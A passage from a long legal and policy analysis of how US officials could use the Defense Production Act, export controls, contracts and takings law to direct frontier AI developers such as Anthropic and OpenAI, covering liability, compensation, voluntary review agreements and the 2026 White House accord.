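A developer that gave the Pentagon priority after a phone call could rely on this decision, although courts outside the appeals court's region needn't follow it. The developer would be less safe if the caller told it to drop its usage limits, because lawyers disagree about whether the DPA lets anyone rewrite a supplier's terms, whereas officials in the 1960s plainly had the power to enforce their request. The developer would be wise to ask for a written order.

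Customers could also argue that the developer's own decisions caused their losses. Eastern blamed bad management at Douglas, and Ainsworth excused only delays that the government's policy had proximately caused. In the earlier example of an order for 15,000 accelerators, the developer could either slow its training run or cut its customers' capacity by 22 per cent. If it protected the training run, a customer could say that this choice, not the order, had caused the cut. The developer could answer that the regulations let it decide which unrated work to postpone and that the statute covers indirect results. That is a good answer, but it would be much weaker if the developer had left chips idle.

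The Defense Production Act's liability shield may not let the developer keep money for a service it never provided. A customer that paid in advance could argue that a refund is neither damages nor a penalty.

### Protection from a lawsuit is not a promise to pay

If someone wins damages from the developer despite the shield, the government doesn't have to reimburse the developer. The Supreme Court reached that result in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), a case about two makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. One of them, Thompson, at first declined to bid for the work, according to the earlier appeals court opinion on Justia. The government then used the DPA to make it produce the herbicide to a military formula.

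Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they attributed to dioxin, a toxic by-product. The manufacturers set up a $180 million settlement fund in 1984, to which Hercules contributed about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. The two companies also spent more than $9 million on their defence. Both asked the government to repay them, and Thompson argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover the company's losses when it forced the company to take the contract.

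The Court rejected the claim by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the DPA's liability protection provides "immunity, not indemnity". He also doubted that a contracting officer would have promised open-ended indemnity, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer said the companies should have had a chance to prove that the government had accepted the risk. The companies alleged that the government knew more about the danger than they did and had overridden at least one company's objections.

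The Supreme Court left open whether the shield covers claims by injured third parties. The government argued that the shield protects a supplier only from customers whose orders the government's work delays or displaces. On that reading, a developer forced to supply a model for autonomous weapons couldn't use the shield against a claim by someone the weapon injured by mistake.

Anthropic might instead use the government contractor defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects a supplier that followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned officials of dangers the officials didn't know about. Anthropic's warnings that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare would help it meet the second requirement. The first would be harder to meet if officials had only struck out a usage limit and left the model's design to the company.

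A developer that expects such claims should ask for a written indemnity before it delivers. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 1431, lets the President authorize special terms in defense contracts, and presidents have used it to allow indemnities. The Court cited this procedure as a reason not to infer an unwritten promise to indemnify.

### Customers cut off by an export order

The DPA protects a company from liability only when it is complying with orders under that Act, and the Export Control Reform Act and the Arms Export Control Act have no equivalent protection. A developer that cuts off customers to obey an export order must rely on contract law for a defense.

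American courts generally excuse a company from a contractual duty if a government order forbids performing it, unless the company was at fault or had agreed to bear the risk. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, has a similar rule for sales of goods. Under its official comments, which Ainsworth quotes, the test is whether the seller believed in good faith that the order was valid. A subscription to a model isn't clearly a sale of goods, but a judge could apply the same principle.

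Most large contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses delays or failures caused by events outside a party's control. Whether the event must be unforeseeable depends on the wording. In the Eastern case, the clause listed acts of government, so the manufacturer didn't have to show that the particular act was unforeseeable. Ainsworth read general words such as "causes beyond Seller's control" as usually covering only unforeseeable events. Since June 2026, a frontier developer can't easily claim that an export order was unforeseeable, so it should name such orders in its new contracts.

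Informal government pressure can also excuse a company from performing a contract. In *Harriscom Svenska v. Harris Corp.* (1993), an American radio maker stopped supplying a Swedish distributor with parts for Iran after the government pressed it to withdraw from that market. Its agreement with officials described the withdrawal as voluntary, but a federal appeals court still excused the company, because the government could have compelled it to stop.

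If a Canadian customer had sued Anthropic over losing access, Anthropic would have had a strong defence because the June letter covered that customer. Against an American customer, it would have had to argue that it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. An American company with a few verified users could have replied that Anthropic should at least have kept its account open. If Sacks's account is right, that customer could also have blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the fault when officials first asked. Legion LegalTech, the customer that went to court over its loss of access, sued the government instead. Developers' standard terms usually let them suspend a service and cap what they owe, which makes suing them less attractive.

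A foreign court may not accept an American order as an excuse for breaking a contract. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop companies, including the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch court ordered one of those subsidiaries, Sensor Nederland, to deliver its equipment anyway, because the court didn't accept that the United States could regulate a Dutch company in this way. A developer that sells through a European subsidiary could face the same conflict.

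### Suppliers and investors

An export ban may stop a developer from earning money, but the developer must normally still pay its bills. Renting chips remains lawful, so it must keep paying its cloud provider unless their contract allows otherwise. If the developer has committed to buying years of computing, these payments could be a more serious problem than its customers' claims.

The DPA's protection from liability can also hurt a developer. If a rated order forces a cloud provider to give the Pentagon chips that the developer had contracted to use, the developer can't claim damages from the provider.

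Investors' rights depend on the documents they signed. An investor that has promised money in stages may be able to withhold the next payment if an order badly damages the business, and a lender may be able to demand early repayment. The clauses that allow this often exclude changes in law that affect a whole industry, so a letter to a single developer might cause it more trouble with its investors than a rule that also covers all its competitors.

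### Contracts with the government itself

Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon originally agreed to Anthropic's usage limits. Once an agency signs a contract, it generally has the same duties as a private buyer. Under the standard federal terms for commercial products, the agency can change the contract only with the supplier's written agreement. Other federal contracts often let officials change the work within the contract's general scope and adjust the price. But removing a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would be hard to describe as a change within that scope.

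If the Pentagon broke the contract's limits on use, Anthropic could claim damages but generally couldn't get a court order enforcing the contract. Anthropic would also have trouble proving its loss, because the natural measure is the difference in price between a restricted and an unrestricted licence, and it has never sold an unrestricted one.

An easier way for the government to leave a contract it dislikes is "termination for convenience". Most procurement contracts let an agency do this whenever ending the contract is in the government's interest. The agency must pay for completed work and certain costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. If an agency ends a $200 million contract after receiving $60 million of services, the developer keeps the $60 million and recovers its reasonable closing costs, but not the profit it would have made on the other $140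 million. Courts rarely interfere unless officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion.

An agency can terminate a contract, but termination doesn't give it a new licence without the old limits. The Pentagon would need Anthropic's consent or some other legal power to keep using the model without those limits.

That power might come from a later change in the law. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government isn't liable under its own contracts when its "public and general" acts interfere with them. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the Army, but the government's wartime railroad agency stopped carrying silk by freight, and the price fell before his silk arrived. He couldn't recover his loss because the freight rule applied to everyone and wasn't a way for the Army to escape its bargain.

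*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows the limits of the sovereign acts defence. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising to let them count "supervisory goodwill", an accounting asset, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress banned the practice in 1989, and regulators then seized some of the banks for having too little capital. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach by seven votes to two, though the majority didn't agree on all the reasons. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality, accepted that Congress could change the law but held that the government had taken on the risk of such a change. He rejected the sovereign acts defence because the new law had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own promises.

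Under *Winstar*, the sovereign acts defence would be weak for a directive that removed two limits from Anthropic's contract, because the directive's whole purpose would be to free the Pentagon from a promise. The defence would be stronger for a statute that regulated military AI from every supplier. A developer could strengthen its position by writing into the contract who bears the cost if the law changes. Even then, it would win only money, and the Pentagon could keep using the model as the new law allowed.

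### When an order takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The government owes this even when it takes possession of a business only briefly. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had seized a mine for about five and a half months in 1943 to prevent a strike, while the company's managers kept running it on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and upheld an award of $2,241.26, the extra cost of wage increases that the government had imposed. A developer would therefore have a strong claim to compensation if the government took over its data centre, even if its own engineers kept running it.

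A company that loses only a contract because of government action usually gets no compensation. Omnia Commercial had the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate at a below-market price. In 1918 the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output of plate for the year, so Omnia could not buy the steel. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which had become impossible to perform. An AI developer's displaced customers are in the same position, so under the DPA they may have no claim against either the developer or the government.

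A developer that rents chips might avoid this result if it leases a particular building or set of machines. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government requisitioned power from a plant at Niagara Falls, which cut off water that a paper mill had a right to use. The mill won compensation because its right to the water was property. A cloud provider's general promise of computing capacity looks more like Omnia's contract.

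For model weights, the most useful precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on research into the safety and effects of its pesticides and submitted the results to the Environmental Protection Agency. It objected when the agency proposed to disclose some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property because their value comes from the owner's right to exclude others.

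But the Court protected only part of Monsanto's data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised confidentiality for material that a company marked as a trade secret, so breaking that promise could be a taking. The law made no such promise before 1972. After 1978, Monsanto knew how the agency might use its data and chose to submit it in return for permission to sell pesticides.

Weights are valuable for the same reason as Monsanto's data, so a forced copy probably takes property even though the developer keeps the original. The government's best argument would be that the developer had agreed to hand over the weights. That argument would be strong if an export rule announced in advance that licence applicants must provide their weights, but weak if officials ordered delivery under the DPA.

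Under most export controls, the government doesn't take possession of any property, so a court would judge them as regulation. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1922 that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far". Since *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts have considered the owner's loss relative to the value of the whole property, how much the rule upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action.

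Companies in regulated trades have difficulty winning compensation for lost sales they had expected to make. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an importer lost its permits to bring in certain semiautomatic rifles. An appeals court refused compensation because the importer's expectation of selling them had always depended on government permission. Officials would make the same argument about foreign sales of a powerful AI model. A developer would have a stronger claim that the restriction was unexpected if it began offering its model worldwide while Commerce's advisory opinions treated online access as outside export control.

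### Three losses

Suppose a developer's main product earns $10 million a day. Officials could cause it a loss in three ways:

- Commerce issues an export order that leads the developer to switch the product off for 15 days.
- The Pentagon orders a year's use of 15,000 accelerators, for which the market price is $3 an hour each, but pays only $2.
- Officials make the developer hand over a copy of its weights. They keep the copy secret and use it only for government work. A willing customer would pay $200 million a year for a similar licence.

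| Order | Loss | Would the government probably have to pay? |
|---|---:|---|
| 15-day shutdown | $150 million in revenue | No |
| Compelled sale at $2 an hour | $131 million | Yes |
| Copy of the weights | $200 million for each year of use | Yes, though the amount would be disputed |

The claim over the shutdown is the weakest. The product earns $3.65 billion a year, so the 15-day shutdown cost the developer about 4 per cent of its annual revenue. The developer still owns everything it had before. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building wasn't automatically a taking of the land. The government could also argue that its order didn't require the developer to cut off Americans. If officials had instead occupied the data centre and run the product themselves for those 15 days, the government would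 owe compensation under *Pewee Coal*.

The price of the compelled sale should be easier to dispute. The DPAS rules entitle the developer to its regular price, so it should first claim the $1 shortfall under the contract. If officials forced it to perform at $2 without a valid agreement on price, it could claim a taking. In *United States v. New River Collieries* (1923), the Supreme Court awarded a coal owner the market price after the government requisitioned its coal and offered less than foreign buyers were paying. The developer should object in writing before it starts work, or the government will say that the developer accepted the lower price.

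Compensation for the weights would depend on what the government did with its copy. A court usually awards market value, so a developer that had spent $1 billion on training couldn't recover that whole sum just because the government also used the model. It could claim about $200 million for each year of use. If no comparable licence existed, each side would hire experts to estimate what one would have cost. If officials gave the copy to a competitor or let it leak, the developer might lose most of the model's commercial value and could claim far more.

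### Where to claim, and why the order usually stands

A company generally has to bring a claim against the federal government for more than $10,000, whether for breach of contract or a taking, in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Judges there decide cases without a jury, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. If the company has an ordinary procurement contract, it must first submit its claim to the contracting officer, and it may appeal the officer's decision to an administrative board instead of going to the court.

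The developer also needs to plan the order of its lawsuits. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a case if the same plaintiff already has one pending in another court on substantially the same facts. A developer that first asks a district court to cancel an order may therefore have to finish that case before it seeks money in the Court of Federal Claims. It normally has six years to file the money claim.

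The right to compensation doesn't let the developer stop the order. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company can't get an injunction against a lawful taking for public use when it can sue for payment afterwards. The steel companies won an injunction in 1952 because Truman had no authority to seize their mills, not because he hadn't paid for them. A developer that wants to keep its weights must likewise show that the order is unlawful.

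The cost may not deter officials either. Judgments for takings usually come out of the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation at the Treasury, so taxpayers pay and the agency that issued the order may lose nothing from its own budget. But in contract disputes under the ordinary procurement rules, the agency is supposed to reimburse the fund. Either kind of payment can take years, and some of the banks' claims after *Winstar* were in court for well over a decade. By the time a frontier developer was paid, the model that officials had copied would probably be obsolete.

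## Could the powers be combined to run an AI company in practice?

Every power discussed so far leaves a frontier developer free to refuse something, so officials who wanted to run the company without buying it would have to combine several. Suppose they want the developer to give the military priority use of its computing capacity, restrict access to its model weights to approved staff, release new models only with the officials' permission, train a model for the armed forces, and accept a director they have chosen.

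| Aim | Best available power | Strongest objection | What officials would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call on computing | Rated orders, plus an allocation order to reserve capacity | Commerce's policy is to allocate only when rated orders can't secure enough supply | A permanent claim, because Title I of the DPA is temporary |
| Approved staff only | A licence requirement for the weights under the EAR or ITAR | Commerce removed model weights from its control list in November | A say over US citizens and permanent residents |
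| Release with permission | An "is informed" letter | Answering questions over the internet may not be an export | Power over a release to Americans alone |
| A military model | A rated order, with a Commerce directive if the developer rejects it | The developer doesn't perform that service | Researchers willing to do the work |
| A director | A CFIUS agreement | There may be no foreign investment to review | A way to insist if the developer turns the investor away |

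Officials could fill two of these gaps through contracts. A company needs a facility clearance for classified work, which requires its senior manager and security officer to hold clearances. If the company has significant foreign ownership, the Pentagon may also require it to have Pentagon-approved outside directors. But a developer can avoid these requirements by declining classified work.

The gap in the government's power over releases may grow. In June Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off its models for everyone. HSF Kramer notes that the company then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check nationality could respond to the next letter by blocking foreign users and continuing to serve Americans.

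The five aims also conflict with one another. Suppose the developer has 600 researchers, 200 of them foreign persons. If officials bar the foreign persons from access to the weights and a quarter of the other 400 resign in protest, only 300 people are left to train the military model.

Commerce, the Pentagon, State and the Treasury would also have to cooperate, because no single department holds all these powers. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced in October, could bring them together. Its members include Hegseth and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The President can tell his departments to coordinate, but a task force doesn't add to the powers Congress gave them.

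### Trading a licence for cooperation

Officials could work around some of these gaps by using a power to forbid as a bargaining tool. Commerce would send the developer a letter requiring a licence for its newest model. The developer would apply, and while it waited, officials would raise their other requests. If the developer agreed to them, Commerce would grant the licence or withdraw the letter.

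Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year, 40 per cent of it abroad, and that all its foreign sales depend on the new model. A 90-day wait would cost it nearly $1 billion. If the military model would cost $400 million to train and the Pentagon offered $300 million, agreeing would cost the developer $100 million. Agreeing would therefore be cheaper, even if the developer's lawyers were certain of winning a case that took three months.

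No statute would have compelled the developer to train the model, and its promise doesn't have to appear in the licence. When Commerce withdrew its June restrictions, for example, it recorded Anthropic's security commitments and reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke them. A court might reject a demand for a military model or a new director because, unlike a demand for better safeguards, it is mostly unrelated to the risk that justified the restriction. But a company that has just recovered its foreign business has little reason to sue.

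The June order may already have worked as a control on release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The article infers that they then used export law to keep the model from Americans as well. Commerce's second letter gives that inference some support, because it named more than 100 American organizations as approved users even though their American staff had never needed a licence.

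Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February but cooperated with Commerce in June. The June threat carried a much larger financial loss, since it affected the company's business worldwide. Commerce's request was also easier to accept, because Anthropic wanted its safeguards to work. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get results faster by cooperating than by suing. That is reasonable advice about safeguards, but one case is little evidence of how a developer would respond if officials asked for a seat on its board.

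Carrying out the threat would also hurt the government. A developer that has lost its foreign revenue has less money to build the computing capacity the military wants, and American users may lose access. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that more than 80 security leaders called the June shutdown reckless. The Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs that an earlier version of Mythos found.

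### People who can leave

The DPA gives officials no power to conscript researchers. Its priorities power excludes employment contracts. Managers who wilfully disobey an order to their company can go to prison, but employees don't disobey it by resigning.

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice let prosecutors jail workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. Congress followed the same principle in 1947 when it let presidents ask a court to suspend for up to 80 days a strike that endangers national health or safety, but specified that the act didn't make it illegal for an individual to quit.

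The amendment allows some compulsory public service. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, so Congress could in theory draft AI researchers. It would first have to restore the power to draft anyone, which lapsed in 1973, and the researchers would become soldiers rather than employees of the developer. In 1944, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law letting the government assign civilians to war work, but Congress never passed it.

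AI researchers also have unusual bargaining power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Those employees were defending their chief executive and had an offer from Microsoft, so a dispute over military work might not unite them as much. Officials could offer better pay or appeal to patriotism to keep staff. Under export rules and trade secret law, anyone who left could not take the weights or disclose protected information, but could still work elsewhere.

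Officials would depend on the company's remaining staff to tell them what was possible. A rated order needs a specific delivery date, but engineers can't promise that a training run will produce a model that meets a given standard by then. If the model performed badly, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the team had wilfully held back. If the government had a lawful copy of the weights, it could hire another contractor to adapt them. That would reduce its dependence on the developer for that version, but the government would need the same expertise again for the next one.

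Having the government choose a director would solve little of this. The rest of the board could outvote that director, and under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, no matter who nominated them. The director could warn officials about a company plan only as far as confidentiality rules and the company's agreement with the government allowed.

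### Congress, investors and allies

If Congress lets Title I of the DPA expire on 11 December, officials will find it harder to order a developer to act, but they will still be able to withhold export licences. Trading licences for cooperation will therefore become more important.

Congress could also give officials some of the missing powers. *United States*, an overview by Tam published in late November, describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits and testing before release, and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law. Such a law could cover a model sold only to Americans.

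Investors may be less tolerant of government control than a company's managers. They might accept a military contract but pay less for shares if officials could veto each release. The government would then be making it harder for the company to raise the money its plans depended on.

Foreign governments have their own reasons to seek alternatives to American models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries cut off from these models may turn to Chinese ones. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer, this autumn, saying that Canada wouldn't wait for others to decide the future of AI. He didn't give the June order as his reason, but the order showed how quickly countries that rely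 on American models could lose them.

### Direction by agreement

The administration has relied more on agreements with developers than on orders. The first was the review process in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

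The order requires federal agencies to set up this process but doesn't require any developer to take part. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that sentence limits only section 3, and another provision preserves the departments' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore send Anthropic its export letter ten days later without violating the order. Anthropic couldn't have sued to enforce section 3(c) in any case, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

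The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the process will miss some models if major developers decline to join. Developers that do join may be asked more detailed questions about their models' design and training data. HSF Kramer doubts that joining is voluntary in practice, since a developer that stays out may later receive an export order. But joining doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid an order. Anthropic received one even though it had shown the government its model before release.

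Officials finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in September, so a developer outside that group would have trouble knowing what it was volunteering for.

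OpenAI gave officials a say in a release before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation. The company added that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

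It isn't entirely clear how much control officials had. OpenAI's announcement mentions only sharing information. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, although OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

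No published order required OpenAI to wait, so it could probably have released the model without breaking any law. Doing so would have been risky, because the June letter was still keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 offline when OpenAI agreed to wait. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime". OpenAI presented the delay as the quickest way to get the model to the public. Both descriptions can be true, since a company may choose to cooperate because it fears what will happen if it refuses.

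The third agreement covers how companies supervise their own models. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems;
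- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty and has no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it leaves each company to find its own auditor and doesn't set a common testing method. None of its four commitments limits what Commerce may do to a company that signed. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

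On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but they don't create a legal duty to keep them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding.

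The Federal Trade Commission can still act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it might do so if a developer advertised an external audit that never took place. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, but he would be enforcing consumer law rather than the accord. A developer that announced it was withdrawing from the accord would be much harder to punish. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the material released by October that gave the task force a role in enforcement.

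### Should the government direct AI development?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the government would become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, as AI approached and then passed human abilities. In his view, a start-up couldn't protect its weights and research secrets from Chinese intelligence, and a private chief executive shouldn't command a technology of such military importance. He thought the companies could join the project more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as aircraft makers do, so the government wouldn't need to own them.

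In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the top priority. That rating would help a willing developer obtain chips, but it wouldn't determine who ran the developer. The government hasn't set up such a programme.

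*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that the government probably wouldn't take over the leading AI developers outright, because less disruptive controls could protect national security. Officials would add these controls as AI became more powerful, until they had substantial influence over companies that remained private. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this description, including the reviews before release and the restrictions on foreign access. But government control did not increase steadily. Commerce imposed its strictest control in one evening and withdrew it 18 days later.

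One can argue for some public control without supporting a government project. Transformer, which strongly criticized the June order, still argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society must bear. OpenAI made a related argument in its proposal for a federal framework, noting that only the government has classified intelligence and certain weapons expertise. An August proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would let accredited private examiners help assess developers, but only the government could impose binding penalties.

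Critics worry most about concentrated power. Forethought, a research organization, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading efforts would remove rivals able to check one another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Supporters of a state project can reply that private executives are even less accountable to voters. That is a good reason for public oversight, but not for giving one group of officials control over research, military use and commercial release together.

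The government might also favour some companies over others. Krikorian complains that the June order came without a published threshold, a written finding or any means of appeal. He wants officials to supply all of these and to accept an independent check. The Stimson Center warns that officials can use the same controls to reduce danger or to discipline a company they dislike. Secret rules can favour companies that cooperate. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition that included Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen warned that sharing the review framework only with the largest developers could entrench them.

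The harm to innovation is harder to judge. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. If that is right, restricting one American model gives defenders a few months to repair their systems, while its developer loses sales and independent researchers lose access. That time could still be valuable if companies used it to fix the flaws. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) prefers a voluntary standard and calls the companies' commitments largely a positive step, though he thinks important questions remain. A voluntary standard leaves developers freer to experiment, but the developer that most needs stopping can refuse to follow it.
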